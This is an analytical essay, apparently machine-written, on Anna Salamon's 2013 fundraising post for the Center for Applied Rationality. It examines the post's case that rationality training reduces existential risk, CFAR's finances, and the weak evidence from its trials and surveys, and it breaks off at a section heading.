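# Anna Salamon's "Why CFAR?" (2013): the case for rationality training as a way to reduce existential risk

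## The organisation, the post and the money it asked for

*Why CFAR?* is a fundraising post that Anna Salamon published on the forum LessWrong on 28 December 2013. Salamon ran the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that taught methods of clearer thinking at residential workshops. She wrote the post with three colleagues, Kenzi Amodei, Julia Galef and Valentine Smith, and asked readers for the money to keep CFAR open through 2014. She argued that solving humanity's largest problems, whatever they turn out to be, will take people who are competent, see the world accurately and want to do good, and that CFAR could train such people and bring them together.

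Many of the post's readers already knew the terms it relies on. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Some of its members give priority to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Advanced artificial intelligence may be one such risk, and AI safety is the work of keeping these systems from causing catastrophic harm. Epistemic rationality is the ability to form accurate beliefs, especially when data are limited or wishful thinking is tempting. Salamon thought this ability was scarce and could be taught, and most of what is distinctive about CFAR follows from that belief.

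### From a forum to a nonprofit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, started LessWrong in 2009. Its founding texts were the Sequences, several hundred of his essays on probability, evidence and the systematic errors that psychologists have found in human judgement. He had earlier co-founded the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI and in 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

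CFAR grew out of that institute and a frustration with how people talked about AI. In a 2016 New York Times article excerpted in Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Jennifer Kahn reported that Yudkowsky found people dismissive of AI risk and unable to think clearly about it. Salamon had worked at the institute since 2008, and in 2011 she volunteered to find a remedy. The first attempt was a week-long "minicamp" that May and June, with existential risk in its title. A longer boot camp followed over the summer, then three more minicamps between May and July 2012. None of the minicamps brought in enough money to cover its room and board.

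Someone registered CFAR's legal entity in July 2011 as the "Feynman Foundation", and it took the name Center for Applied Rationality a year later. A prospective donor noticed that none of the officers on the 2012 tax filing were on the current staff, and worried that CFAR had lost its leadership. A member of the team explained that some people had filed the papers "just in case", because tax-exempt status takes so long to obtain. According to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, Salamon, Galef, Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012. Galef served as president until 2016.

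In October 2012 the new organisation had, in Salamon's words, "no money and little visible means of obtaining more". CFAR needed a product that would cover its costs and give the staff students on whom to test and revise their classes, so they chose a workshop for paying adults.

AI has a smaller place in the 2013 post than this history might suggest. It comes up mainly in the footnotes, and Salamon presented CFAR as useful to people working on any serious problem. In its US tax filing for 2013, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, CFAR described its mission just as generally, as reviewing the research in psychology and cognitive science, developing practical tools from it, and teaching them to people likely to use them "to philanthropic ends".

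### Inside a workshop

A place at a workshop cost about $3,900. Applicants filled in a short form and then spoke with Salamon or Amodei. Participants lived on site with the instructors for four days or slightly longer, with about four participants per instructor. Afterwards, each had six one-hour phone sessions with an instructor to help them apply the techniques. CFAR refunded participants who later decided the workshop had not been worth it. It also gave financial aid, with an applicant's inclination to do good as a major criterion. Recipients included staff of MIRI and several effective altruist organisations.

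CFAR ran seven of these workshops in 2013. Salamon counted roughly 350 alumni by the end of that year. They included engineers from Google and Facebook, scientists, start-up founders and the high school students of SPARC, a free summer programme for the mathematically gifted that CFAR had helped run since 2012. The earliest workshops had worked only for people who already knew the Sequences. By late 2013, Salamon wrote, a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher had attended without that background and were mostly happy with the workshops.

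The teaching came in short classes, each built around one technique. The "inner simulator" class shows what CFAR meant by epistemic rationality in everyday matters. For example, a manager might promise a client that a project will be finished by Thursday, and believe it. The exercise is to picture Thursday evening with the project still unfinished and notice how surprising that feels. If it isn't surprising at all, the manager never really expected to meet the deadline. Salamon's own example was whether your mother will actually enjoy the potted plant you are thinking of giving her. The class taught people to distinguish what they say they believe from what they actually expect, and the staff hoped they would then apply this skill to harder subjects.

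Goal factoring, another CFAR technique, concerns action more than belief. A person picks something they do regularly, lists every purpose it serves, and looks for a better way to serve each one. Somebody who dislikes their weekly evening class in Spanish might find that they go to learn the language, see friends, and get out of the house. An hour with a tutor and a regular dinner with the friends might serve all three purposes better. Finally, the person imagines having made the change and checks whether anything still feels lost. Lingering reluctance usually means that the list left out a purpose, perhaps getting the teacher's approval, which is awkward to write down. This check also relies partly on the inner simulator.

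Neither technique is unusual. CFAR was betting that people would benefit from practising them together for several days and getting follow-up by telephone. Salamon acknowledged that the evidence was thin. A small randomised trial of the 2012 minicamps had not settled whether they were useful.

### The appeal

Ten donors had together put up $150,000 to match other people's gifts dollar for dollar until 31 January 2014. If those gifts reached $150,000, CFAR would receive $300,000 in total.

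Donors may suspect that the people matching their gifts would have given the money anyway, and Salamon addressed this directly. Matt Wage, who had pledged the last $50,000, had promised not to give it to CFAR unless other donors filled the match. In that final third of the drive, a donor's dollar could therefore bring in a second dollar that CFAR would not otherwise have received. Salamon reported no such promise from the other nine matchers, and she noted in a footnote that a dollar given becomes two dollars received only "given some simplifications".

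CFAR's fixed costs were about $40,000 a month: $7,000 for the office, $3,000 for sundries and $30,000 for pay. Five people earned salaries of $3,500 a month, or $42,000 a year before tax, and two more worked roughly full-time for hourly wages. CFAR had essentially no savings and a $30,000 loan due in March. Money was short partly because the staff had chosen to run SPARC in the summer of 2013, knowing that it would empty the account at around the time of the winter fundraiser. SPARC's direct costs were about $50,000, of which sponsors covered $20,000. Salamon wrote that if the fundraiser went poorly, CFAR would not have enough money to continue its core operations.

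Readers reported their donations in the comments, mostly $100 to a few thousand dollars. One gave $750 to reward CFAR for finally publishing its case. The largest reported gift was $40,000, from a user named pengvado. Another reader asked whether CFAR could verify it and was told that the cheque had arrived. The gift equalled a month of fixed costs and more than a quarter of what the match required. The fundraiser succeeded, according to a later comment.

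### Whether the workshops paid for CFAR

Salamon claimed that CFAR's workshops brought in more cash than they cost, so donations were not subsidising the people who attended. She said the surplus subsidised the rest of CFAR, but that CFAR could not yet run workshops often enough to cover its core operations.

The tax returns confirm that CFAR had almost no reserves. It ended 2013 with net assets of $3,727 after a deficit of nearly $84,000, and its only liability was $30,000, the same amount as the loan. CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2014 shows that its finances recovered.

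| | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions and grants | $346,064 | $857,842 |
| Programme revenue | $214,544 | $84,147 |
| Total income | $560,681 | $942,162 |
| Total spending | $644,478 | $817,941 |
| Surplus or deficit | −$83,797 | +$124,221 |
| Net assets at year's end | $3,727 | $127,948 |

Salamon's breakdown from the end of 2014 is a better guide to the workshops' finances. Nine workshops that year brought in about $435,000 and had about $210,000 in non-staff costs, which left $225,000. CFAR's basic running costs were about $42,000 a month, or $504,000 over the year. The workshops therefore covered about 45% of those costs, leaving a gap of $279,000. A filled match in the previous winter's fundraising drive would have closed that gap with about $20,000 to spare.

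Both claims hold up, and one of the forecasts was very accurate. In 2013 Salamon predicted a profit of about $25,000 from each full workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, before staff time and rent. The 2014 figures work out at exactly $25,000 a workshop, even though that year's nine workshops included some in Australia, England and New York.

Salamon's figure for workshop revenue in 2013, $435,000, is five times the $84,147 of programme revenue in CFAR's return for that year. The likeliest explanation is that CFAR recorded most of the workshop fees as contributions. The nine workshops had 188 participants. Salamon's figure implies that they paid an average of about $2,300 each, which is plausible for a $3,900 workshop with generous financial aid, whereas the return's figure implies an implausible $450 or so. Her total for the year's spending, about $840,000, is also within 3% of the total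 in the return. But the return doesn't break down the contributions, so this explanation remains an inference, and the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the return's programme revenue figure either.

The claim about subsidy is true at the margin, since each additional workshop left CFAR with more cash and no donor was paying for a participant's bed and meals. But Salamon left staff time out of the profit on each workshop. If designing, teaching and following up the workshops took up more than about 45% of CFAR's basic costs in 2014, then donors were paying for part of the workshops once those costs are counted. That seems quite likely, because the workshop was CFAR's main product. Donors might not have minded, since Salamon was asking them to fund the development of a curriculum, and that development happened in the workshops.

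At $25,000 per workshop, CFAR would have needed to run about twenty a year to support itself from workshops alone. Salamon said in the post that demand was not yet reliable enough for that, and she listed a revenue base that could grow first among her goals for 2014. CFAR did not move towards supporting itself through workshops. Rice and Naik count nine main workshops in 2014, four in 2015 and eight in 2017. In 2019, CFAR had taken in about $1.5 million by 1 December, 84% of it from grants.

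## How training thinkers was meant to reduce existential risk

In *Why CFAR?*, Salamon gave CFAR's long-term goal as creating "people who can and will solve important problems". She didn't set out her reasoning in numbered steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can be sure yet which of humanity's problems matter most, or what would solve them.
2. Solving them will take people who combine competence, epistemic rationality and do-gooding.
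3. CFAR can produce more of these people by choosing promising applicants, teaching them, and bringing them into each other's company.
4. They will then work out which problems matter most, and go and work on them.

The argument suits people who are unsure which danger is greatest. They might do better to pay for people who could find out than for work on one danger, such as telescopes to look for asteroids. This is how a group worried about human extinction came to teach goal factoring to software engineers. But training people may not reduce the risk, because an able, clear-headed and generous person might still pick the wrong problem, or pick the right one and decide that it is hopeless.

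### Three properties in one person

Salamon defined competence as the ability to get things done in the real world, which includes following through on plans, pushing past fear, organising a team and running a business. Her definition of epistemic rationality also covered seeing accurately when the conventional wisdom is wrong. Do-gooding requires action as well as kindness, so somebody who is heartbroken about malaria but never does anything about it would not qualify. A do-gooder wants the world to be better for everybody, tends to jump in and start or support projects, and keeps looking for ones that might help a lot.

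In *Why CFAR's Mission?* (2016), Salamon gave her fullest explanation of why good intentions, competence and accurate beliefs are each not enough on their own. Good intentions, she argued, had contributed to some of history's disasters. Competence is enough for familiar work. Someone good at sweeping can sweep one floor, and someone energetic who notices what works and gets faster can sweep 250. But 10²⁵ floors would take eight billion people about 40 million years, even if each swept one floor a second. Anyone who succeeded would have to invent a completely new method, and would need accurate beliefs about the world to find it. Salamon thought the most important problems, such as AI risk, resembled the 10²⁵ floors. But accurate beliefs alone produce what she called "straw lesswrongers", who can find the flaws in a false statement but couldn't launch a start-up.

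The example of the floors illustrates the idea, but it doesn't show that the world's largest problems are like that. Smallpox was one of the largest, and it was closer to the 250 floors, because people ended it mostly by organising the delivery of a vaccine whose basic principle doctors had known since the 1790s.

Existential risk fits her picture better, and Ben Hoffman, one of the donors who matched gifts in the 2013 fundraiser, gave a good example of why in *CFAR - Second Impression and a Bleg*. He described trying to estimate how likely one world-changing event was. His intuitive estimates were about 2% for any one year, 5% for a decade and 6% for a century. These can't all be right, because a steady 2% a year comes to about 18% over a decade and 87% over a century, while 6% a century is only about 0.06% a year. Hoffman also found that he agreed with whichever writer on AI risk he had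 read last, although the writers disagreed with one another. He had money and wanted to help, but he was afraid of simply giving to whoever had most recently convinced him.

By the end of 2015 CFAR was describing the three properties as "one pillar, not three". A person who is always late, for instance, may have some part of their mind that wrongly expects to be on time, or that doesn't believe lateness does any harm. Correcting the belief should correct the behaviour, which would make competence a kind of epistemic rationality. The staff thought something similar happened with do-gooding, because people who faced what was at stake sometimes discovered that they already cared. They admitted that their evidence for this was informal and anecdotal. If clear thinking doesn't affect do-gooding in this way, a course in it will mostly produce clear thinkers who keep whatever aims they arrived with.

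### Why thinking, and not money or awareness

In 2016, Salamon argued to people who would rather raise money that knowing how to spend it well is scarcer than money. She thought that raising awareness could do harm if political attention grew faster than insight on a subject as confusing as AI risk. She still asked for donations. She believed that CFAR and MIRI were short of funds, and that small donors could outdo the big foundations because they could put far more thought into each dollar.

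Salamon also favoured looking for people who already thought well, but she expected to find too few. She reasoned that anyone with huge amounts of all three properties would already have found the important problems and be working on them, so there could be no more such people than the small number already doing effective work.

This is the weakest part of her case, because counting the people who work effectively on the right problems requires knowing which problems are right. A brilliant epidemiologist who has considered AI risk and thinks it overblown would count as lacking something. A commenter called ZoltanBerrigomo also objected that having a large effect on the world takes luck and a talent for persuading people who aren't reasoning carefully. Another reader replied that if luck matters, it helps to have more capable people trying. That is true, but it doesn't justify the upper limit,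 because there could be many capable people who have been unlucky, and a recruiter could find them.

A reader called elharo, who had taken CFAR's training, disagreed with Salamon and thought the main problem was people's motives rather than their reasoning. He argued that people neglect distant strangers because they don't care about them, and that those who deny climate change are mostly protecting their own interests, so better reasoning wouldn't change what they do. Elharo seems to be right about problems with a known remedy. But nobody in 2016 knew how to remedy the dangers of advanced AI, and caring more would not have been enough to find out.

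Salamon also had to show that good thinking can be taught. She pointed to students who develop "mathematical maturity", to programmers who find their eighth language much easier than their first, and to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose training improved people's forecasts. Learners in these fields soon find out whether they were right, which is much harder with existential risk. When a commenter asked what real problems CFAR's students had solved, Salamon replied that she did not yet know of "any discoveries of note", but she gave small examples, such as estimating how much time a person will spend commuting next year.

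### SPARC and the future AI scientist

Salamon discussed AI directly in 2013 when she explained why CFAR ran SPARC, the summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers. She wrote that if AI turns out to pose significant risks this century, there is a significant chance that at least one key figure in its development will have had outstanding maths results in high school. A larger SPARC, open to talent from all over the world, might reach that person early. In the comments, she said that the programme could influence future technology and that other organisations would find it much harder to run.

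The premise about maths results is modest and very probably true. The difficulty is reaching the right teenager. About 600 students compete in the International Mathematical Olympiad every year, so a camp for 30 would miss nearly all of them even if it admitted only competitors. Salamon's argument depended on SPARC growing, but SPARC has stayed small. Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*, a funding appeal, describes a free ten-day programme for roughly 30 students. The odds of reaching someone who matters improve if AI has many key figures, or if students pass on what they learned to equally gifted friends.

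Accounts differ on how much SPARC was about AI from the start. A former student wrote in *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!* that people around CFAR had set it up to interest maths students in effective altruism and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. But this student attended years later and knew about the origins only second-hand. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Teaching Today's AI Students to Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman taught classes there, but the instructors encouraged students to do good in any field and did not push them towards AI. The two accounts are compatible, since teenagers who spend two weeks around AI researchers may become interested in AI without being pushed.

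A major funder shared Salamon's hope. Open Philanthropy recommended a renewal grant of $560,000 over two years, partly because it hoped SPARC would make exceptional students more aware of effective altruism. The grant does not show that SPARC had changed what its students went on to do.

### A hedge for MIRI

One reader of the 2013 post called CFAR MIRI's "ultimate hedge". The reader reasoned that if MIRI had misunderstood what the world needed, people trained by CFAR would notice and do what was needed instead.

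A reader had imagined MIRI aiming at the wrong thing, but Yudkowsky preferred to imagine it aiming at the right thing and falling short. If nothing MIRI did worked, or if everything worked and still wasn't enough, he wrote, CFAR was trying for "a fully generic bonus on paths unseen in advance". Another commenter noticed the change and asked whether he had made it because he couldn't see how MIRI's work might be harmful.

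Unlike the other version, the hedge works only if the people CFAR trains can see mistakes that MIRI's own staff can't. But the two groups had a lot in common, since CFAR had grown out of the same institute and drew on the same essays. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), held two months before the fundraising post, Yudkowsky said MIRI should hand as much of its community growth as possible to CFAR. That makes CFAR and MIRI seem more like parts of one strategy than independent bets.

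A sceptic in the thread doubted that CFAR's training could overcome this kind of group loyalty. CFAR replied that it hoped to do so by bringing in good thinkers with different starting views, affiliations and styles of thought, rather than by being extraordinarily unbiased itself. This is a sensible answer, but dissenters only help if somebody with influence listens to them. Yudkowsky's argument for a generic bonus is easier to defend because it assumes much less, only that people who think a little better should do a little better at almost anything.

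### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Several readers in 2013 liked CFAR but doubted it was the best place for their money. One compared it with GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most effective, and with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which builds the effective altruism movement. Hoffman answered with a deliberately simple model in which a donation to a direct charity helps n people, while the same donation to CFAR gets two ineffective givers to give effectively. If each of them then gives as much as the original donor, together they help 2n people, so the donation to CFAR does twice as much good.

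Another commenter objected that the movement-building groups were growing too, and that GiveWell had been more than doubling every year on measures such as its number of donors. That growth would make it much harder for training to be the better use of a donation. The table adds the chance that training succeeds and the growth of a rival to Hoffman's model. It assumes for now that a donation to a rival community grows as fast as the community does.

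| Where the donation goes | People helped |
|---|---|
| Direct charity | n |
| CFAR, if training always succeeds | 2n |
| CFAR, if training succeeds 75% of the time | 1.5n |
| CFAR, if training succeeds 50% of the time | n |
| CFAR, if training succeeds 10% of the time | 0.2n |
| Rival growing 50% a year, after one year | 1.5n |
| Rival doubling every year, after one year | 2n |
| Rival doubling every year, after two years | 4n |

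CFAR outperforms the direct charity only if its training succeeds more than half the time. Even if its training always succeeded, CFAR would only match a rival that doubles every year after one year and would fall behind after two, unless its graduates recruited others.

But the growth rate probably overstates the effect of donating to the rival, which would have grown somewhat without the extra donation. If the donation produced only half of one new effective giver, CFAR would be the better choice whenever its training succeeded more than 25% of the time. The growth rate also depends on what you measure. GiveWell reported that unrestricted funding from individuals more than doubled in 2013, from $0.58 million to $1.36 million, while the money it moved to charities from large donors fell.

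Hoffman's model also leaves out time, which could matter more than anything it includes. If people trained by CFAR give effectively for five years instead of once, training has to succeed only 10% of the time to match a single donation to the direct charity. The comparison therefore depends on how often the training worked, how long its effects lasted and what a rival would have done with the same money. Nobody in the thread had figures for any of these. Hoffman wrote that CFAR had so far mainly helped people solve problems in their own lives. He had made his matching pledge conditional on more work on epistemic rationality, including three online randomised experiments and one in person.

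MacAskill and Critch knew the organisations well and ranked them, but their rankings need some caution because each had helped to found the organisation he put first. In *Where I'm giving and why*, MacAskill chose CEA, on the grounds that building a movement is like saving money to give later, at a higher rate of return. In *The 2015 x-risk ecosystem*, Critch put CFAR first per dollar for reducing existential risk, with MIRI close behind.

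Salamon replied in 2013 that donors should support several ways of producing high-impact people. CEA appealed mainly to people who already wanted to do good, while CFAR also attracted entrepreneurs, and people who wanted to improve themselves but had never thought seriously about helping the world. They might start thinking about it after coming into contact with CFAR. This is a good answer if enough of them did start.

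Another reader had asked what CFAR was doing to encourage do-gooding, since its classes seemed to be about the other two properties. A supporter replied that financial aid brought altruists to the workshops, where everyone else spent several days talking with them. The supporter knew of several people who had been inspired by those conversations, including some who were now working together on projects. That is plausible, but it means the altruistic participants were doing most of the teaching in do-gooding.

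It also raised the possibility that CFAR was mostly selecting people rather than changing them. One reader suggested that if CFAR couldn't make people more altruistic, it should restate its goal as finding do-gooders and making them more effective. A defender replied that this already counted as success, and that the other participants' fees helped to pay for it. The reply is reasonable, but it makes CFAR's results harder to judge, because a programme that chooses impressive applicants will have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Suppose that in Hoffman's model training appears to succeed 60% of the time, for an expected 1.2n people helped. If a quarter of those successes would have become effective givers anyway, the true figure is 0.9n, and the direct charity helps more people.

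Perhaps the most basic request was for a typical story, with real cases, of how training somebody at CFAR improves human welfare. Salamon had described the people she wanted to produce but hadn't traced how a workshop led one of them to a result. CFAR took the point seriously, and wrote in its review of 2015 that by the end of 2014 it had workshops that participants liked a lot, but still had to find out whether it could turn them into something with the potential for large impact. Its first concrete answer was a three-week summer programme that MIRI paid it to run, for mathematicians who might go into AI safety research. MIRI hired several of them, though in their case somebody had already decided which problem was important.

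## Whether the workshops changed the people who came

Hoffman's comparison depended on how often the training succeeded, and nobody had a figure for that. At the end of 2013 CFAR had a satisfaction score, a collection of stories and one small experiment. CFAR reported that participants gave an average of 9.3 out of 10 when asked whether they were glad they came, but people can enjoy four days with clever people without being changed by them. Ben Toner, who ran the company Draftable, realised after the July 2012 workshop that employees were working on the wrong things for lack of planning, and fixed the problem immediately. Toner might have noticed it without the workshop.

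### A trial with 32 people

For the first minicamps, CFAR admitted 15 applicants at random and kept 17 others as a control group. Because the choice was random, the two groups were alike on average in everything but the workshop, including their reasons for applying. A year later, the participants' income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen.

Two results were positive. Participants described themselves as more relaxed and less easily made nervous (p = 0.002), and as more confident that they could solve problems (p = 0.007). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the workshop had no effect. But CFAR had asked many other questions, and most of the answers showed no clear effect. If a workshop had no effect and was tested on 50 independent measures, there would still be about a 10% chance of at least one p-value of 0.002 or lower.

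Salamon called the disappointing results "non-negligible evidence of absence", which was, if anything, too hard on the workshops. Researchers often express an effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In a simple comparison of two groups, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

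where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. For groups of 15 and 17 this gives about 1.0. An effect that big would lift an average applicant above 84% of the others, which is a lot to ask of a long weekend. To detect a more believable d of 0.4, CFAR would have needed about 98 people in each group. With the groups it had, it would have missed an effect of 0.4 about four times in five.

One reader, Peter Wildeford, had thought the trial showed that CFAR was serious about measuring its impact, and was disappointed that CFAR seemed to ignore the result. He asked what CFAR planned to do in response, and whether any evidence could lead it to shut down or admit that donors had better options. Another reader found the result unsurprising, since a year is a short time for income to change and happiness is hard to shift. Wildeford replied that exercise, at least, ought to be easy to increase, and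 asked why CFAR had measured these things if it didn't expect them to change.

Salamon answered in the comments on *Why CFAR?* that the staff had launched the trial "knowing full well that it was unlikely to tell us much". They had asked a few people a lot of questions to find out which hypotheses to test more carefully later. That is a legitimate use of a pilot study, but she still hadn't named a result that would change CFAR's plans.

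CFAR promised to put the details on its blog soon. Two years later it still had not, and its staff conceded that this was a mistake. They had thought the study too small to be informative.

### One year later

CFAR's next study was larger but had no control group. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys (2015), who worked for CFAR as a researcher, compared what people reported about themselves shortly before a workshop and about a year after it. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, at workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, 135 (69%) took the second. CFAR considered a control group too expensive, since it would have meant finding people who wanted to come and keeping them away for a year.

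| What the survey measured | Who devised the measure | Change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | CFAR | 0.45 |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | CFAR | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work or study | CFAR | 0.36 |
| Feeling less stuck in life | CFAR | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | Psychologists | 0.24 |
| Happiness | Psychologists | 0.19 |
| General life satisfaction | Standard survey question | 0.17 |
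| Confidence in solving problems | Psychologists | 0.16 |
| Emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) | Psychologists | 0.13 |
| Income | CFAR | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Hours worked | CFAR | −0.10 (not significant) |

These changes are mostly small. The fall in neuroticism would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the group to about the 55th, and the largest change in the table would move them to about the 67th. Participants also said they were finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. The two positive results from 2012 appeared again, which makes it less likely that both were flukes. But the effects were far too small for the 2012 trial to detect reliably, so if they are real, finding them then was lucky.

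Participants improved most on CFAR's own questions. Six of the measures that Keys described as CFAR's creations rose significantly, by an average of about 0.32, compared with about 0.17 for the six established measures that rose significantly. This may be because CFAR's questions were closer to what it taught, but the workshop also taught people which answers were desirable. For example, one question asked whether they tried to foresee obstacles before starting a project, and the classes directly covered planning for obstacles. Keys acknowledged this problem and advised putting less weight on the results for planning and for emotions.

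The study provides much less evidence about epistemic rationality, the ability to form accurate beliefs, which set CFAR apart from an ordinary productivity course. Keys noted that this ability was not a focus, though the survey did include a few tests of reasoning. In one, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George isn't, and we don't know whether Anne is. Participants were asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't then Jack is looking at her. Half the participants answered before the workshop, and 34% got it right. The other half answered afterwards, and 43% got it right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

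Three other tests covered overconfidence and two common biases. Half the participants took each test before the workshop and half took it afterwards, which left too few people to detect the biases, let alone a change in them. CFAR had also given a psychologist's rationality questions to people at a LessWrong meetup, but they scored near the maximum, so CFAR needed harder questions for that audience.

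### Other reasons people might improve

People who paid thousands of dollars for a workshop and liked it have a reason to see themselves as improved. Keys pointed out that people might also describe themselves too favorably beforehand, when they are about to meet the instructors. That would partly cancel the bias, but nobody knows by how much.

CFAR's best check on whether participants changed was to send questionnaires to two of each person's friends, before the workshop and again about a year later. In December 2015, Keys wrote that the data were nearly complete and that he would report them, but CFAR seems never to have published the results. Nuño Sempere reviewed CFAR's evidence in a 2018 draft, *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup*, and listed no survey of friends. He could not find the 2012 trial either. The missing survey results are a serious gap because the friends had not taken the classes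 and had less reason than participants to give the answers CFAR hoped for.

Regression to the mean could also produce an improvement. Suppose someone's feeling of being stuck is usually about 5 out of 10 but occasionally reaches 8, and they book a workshop during a bad spell. A year later they will probably be back near 5, even if the workshop is cancelled. Keys replied, fairly, that many people sign up months ahead, which gives them time to recover before the first survey. He also polled five colleagues, who guessed on average that participants arrived at a slightly high point in their lives, but these colleagues had only met the participants at workshops.

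Selection may also explain some of the changes. People who give up a holiday to work on their thinking are probably trying to improve in other ways too, and some would have succeeded without CFAR. The participants were 27 on average, an age when people's lives change quickly. Their satisfaction with their romantic lives rose mainly because the share in a relationship went from 58% to 67%. The workshop may have helped, but some of them would probably have found partners without it.

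Keys had no control group, so he looked for other evidence that the workshops had caused the changes. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at that age, an eighth of the rise he found, and people who waited longer before the second survey had not improved more. He also considered the possibility that the people who never answered the second survey had not changed. In that case, every effect would shrink to 69% of its reported size, and the rise in conscientiousness would be about 0.17.

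I would expect some of the improvement in conscientiousness to survive a proper trial, but this design can't show how much.

 

Sempere was more worried. He cited teaching slides from MIT's Poverty Action Lab in which the choice of method could produce an estimate four or five times the one from a randomised trial, or one about as large in the opposite direction. He thought such errors could swamp effects as small as 0.17.

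### Counting changed lives

In its impact report, CFAR (2017) counted the alumni who had an "increase in expected impact". Alumni qualified if staff judged their new path to be high-impact and substantially better than their old one, and if CFAR had played a significant role in the change. For donors, the minimum was generally an extra $5,000 to effective charities. Staff found 159 such people among 894 alumni, or 18%.

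Roughly half the alumni never filled in the survey, and about a quarter of those who did gave too little information to judge, so CFAR's count may be too low. But the count also relied on alumni's memories and on CFAR's assessment of itself. It also measured something different from personal change. Someone could take a better job because of a person they met at dinner, yet think no more clearly than before.

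The interviews with 22 of the highest-impact alumni address more directly whether the workshops changed people. CFAR asked them what they would be doing if they had never come across it. This was a good question because people could speak well of themselves without crediting the workshop. Some said they had become more willing to consider unusual options, such as finishing a degree early, or better at sorting out conflicting motives. Others regularly used a particular technique. But CFAR had already recognised most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. Among alumni generally, 32% of those whom staff had noted as already involved in effective altruism or the rationality community counted as successes, compared with 14% of the rest. The training may have worked better on committed people, or they may have been on course to succeed without it.

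Sempere disliked testimonials as evidence. He searched for testimonials about nonviolent communication, a method for resolving conflicts, and found equally glowing ones. He expected to find similar praise for a programme almost regardless of how well it worked.

The change of measure also drew criticism on LessWrong. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* proposed giving every participant a standard personality test and Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns, before and after the workshop. The post's author added a correction after learning of the 2015 study. A commenter objected that Raven's Matrices measure fluid intelligence, which almost no training has raised.

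CFAR replied that it was still collecting the 2015 measures and was analysing a couple of years of them together. It said the measures were useful for checking that the workshops were doing something, but were little help in improving a class. Results took months to arrive, didn't show which class had caused a change, and were too noisy to compare one workshop with the next. CFAR was right about the noise, because a typical workshop in 2014 had only about 21 participants. CFAR did have a standard metric, but can be criticised for not publishing it regularly, which left donors unable to tell whether the workshops were improving.

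### Training that did pass a randomised test

Short courses can improve at least one kind of reasoning. In the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock helped to lead, thousands of volunteers forecast world events in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to training on probability and common biases that took less than an hour. Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that the training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over the control group across four years of tournaments.

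They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. In its simplest form, a person who gives 70% to an event that then occurs scores 0.3², or 0.09. A 10% improvement would take an average score from 0.20 to 0.18. That is modest, but an hour is very little time, and the score doesn't depend on people's opinions of themselves.

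This supports Salamon's belief that people can learn to think better, although forecasters work on questions whose answers eventually become known. It doesn't show that a four-day workshop on plans, motives and beliefs has a similar effect. CFAR admired the project in 2013 and hoped to use it to test its own people's forecasting. A randomised comparison of CFAR alumni's forecasts would have tested epistemic rationality far more directly than a question about happiness.

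### What a proper trial would take

Sempere worked out the practical details for ESPR, a European summer camp that teaches gifted teenagers much the same material as SPARC. He had been a student at ESPR and later a junior counsellor. He marked his draft as provisional and asked readers not to base decisions on it yet, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on his conclusions.

The first obstacle to measuring the workshops' effect was the small number of participants. Sempere, in *Power calculations*, used a stricter standard of 90% power and found that a single year with 20 students and 20 controls could reliably detect only an effect size of about 1.05 or more. Four years at that size would lower the threshold to 0.5. Detecting an effect size of 0.2 would take about 13 years, even with 30 students and 60 controls answering every year.

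The staff would also have to turn away some of their best applicants, and Sempere expected resentment if anyone forced them to. To keep up the standard of the camp, they might need to find 90 excellent candidates a year for 30 places. Rejected students could not come the following year or go to SPARC instead, because the control group would then receive the treatment. Some would read the same books at home, so the trial would measure only what the camp added to that reading. Sempere suggested paying everyone to answer the surveys, which would cost at most $3,600 a year, compared with the $150,000 or more it cost to run the camp.

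CFAR was in a better position, because its workshops had 188 participants in 2014 alone. Sempere's earlier draft, *On an RCT for ESPR*, described a design that would admit people at random either this year or next and use those waiting as the control group, so that nobody was turned away for good. He didn't understand why CFAR hadn't done this. Money may be part of the reason, since at the average fee of about $2,300, asking 98 people to wait would have postponed some $225,000 of income, and CFAR did not have a reliable queue of others to fill their places.

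Sempere thought funders shared the blame. If Open Philanthropy accepted case studies now rather than waiting several years for stronger evidence, an organisation had little reason to begin a slow trial that might embarrass it. He also worried that CFAR might reject the measure if a trial came out badly. He proposed deciding beforehand what to measure and how large an effect would justify the cost, which would also have answered Wildeford's question.

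## What CFAR did for AI safety, and how Salamon came to judge it

A workshop can change people without making human extinction any less likely. In 2013 Salamon relied on alumni to connect the two by working out for themselves which problems mattered most. By the end of 2016 CFAR had itself chosen AI safety as the problem to focus on.

### The change of mission

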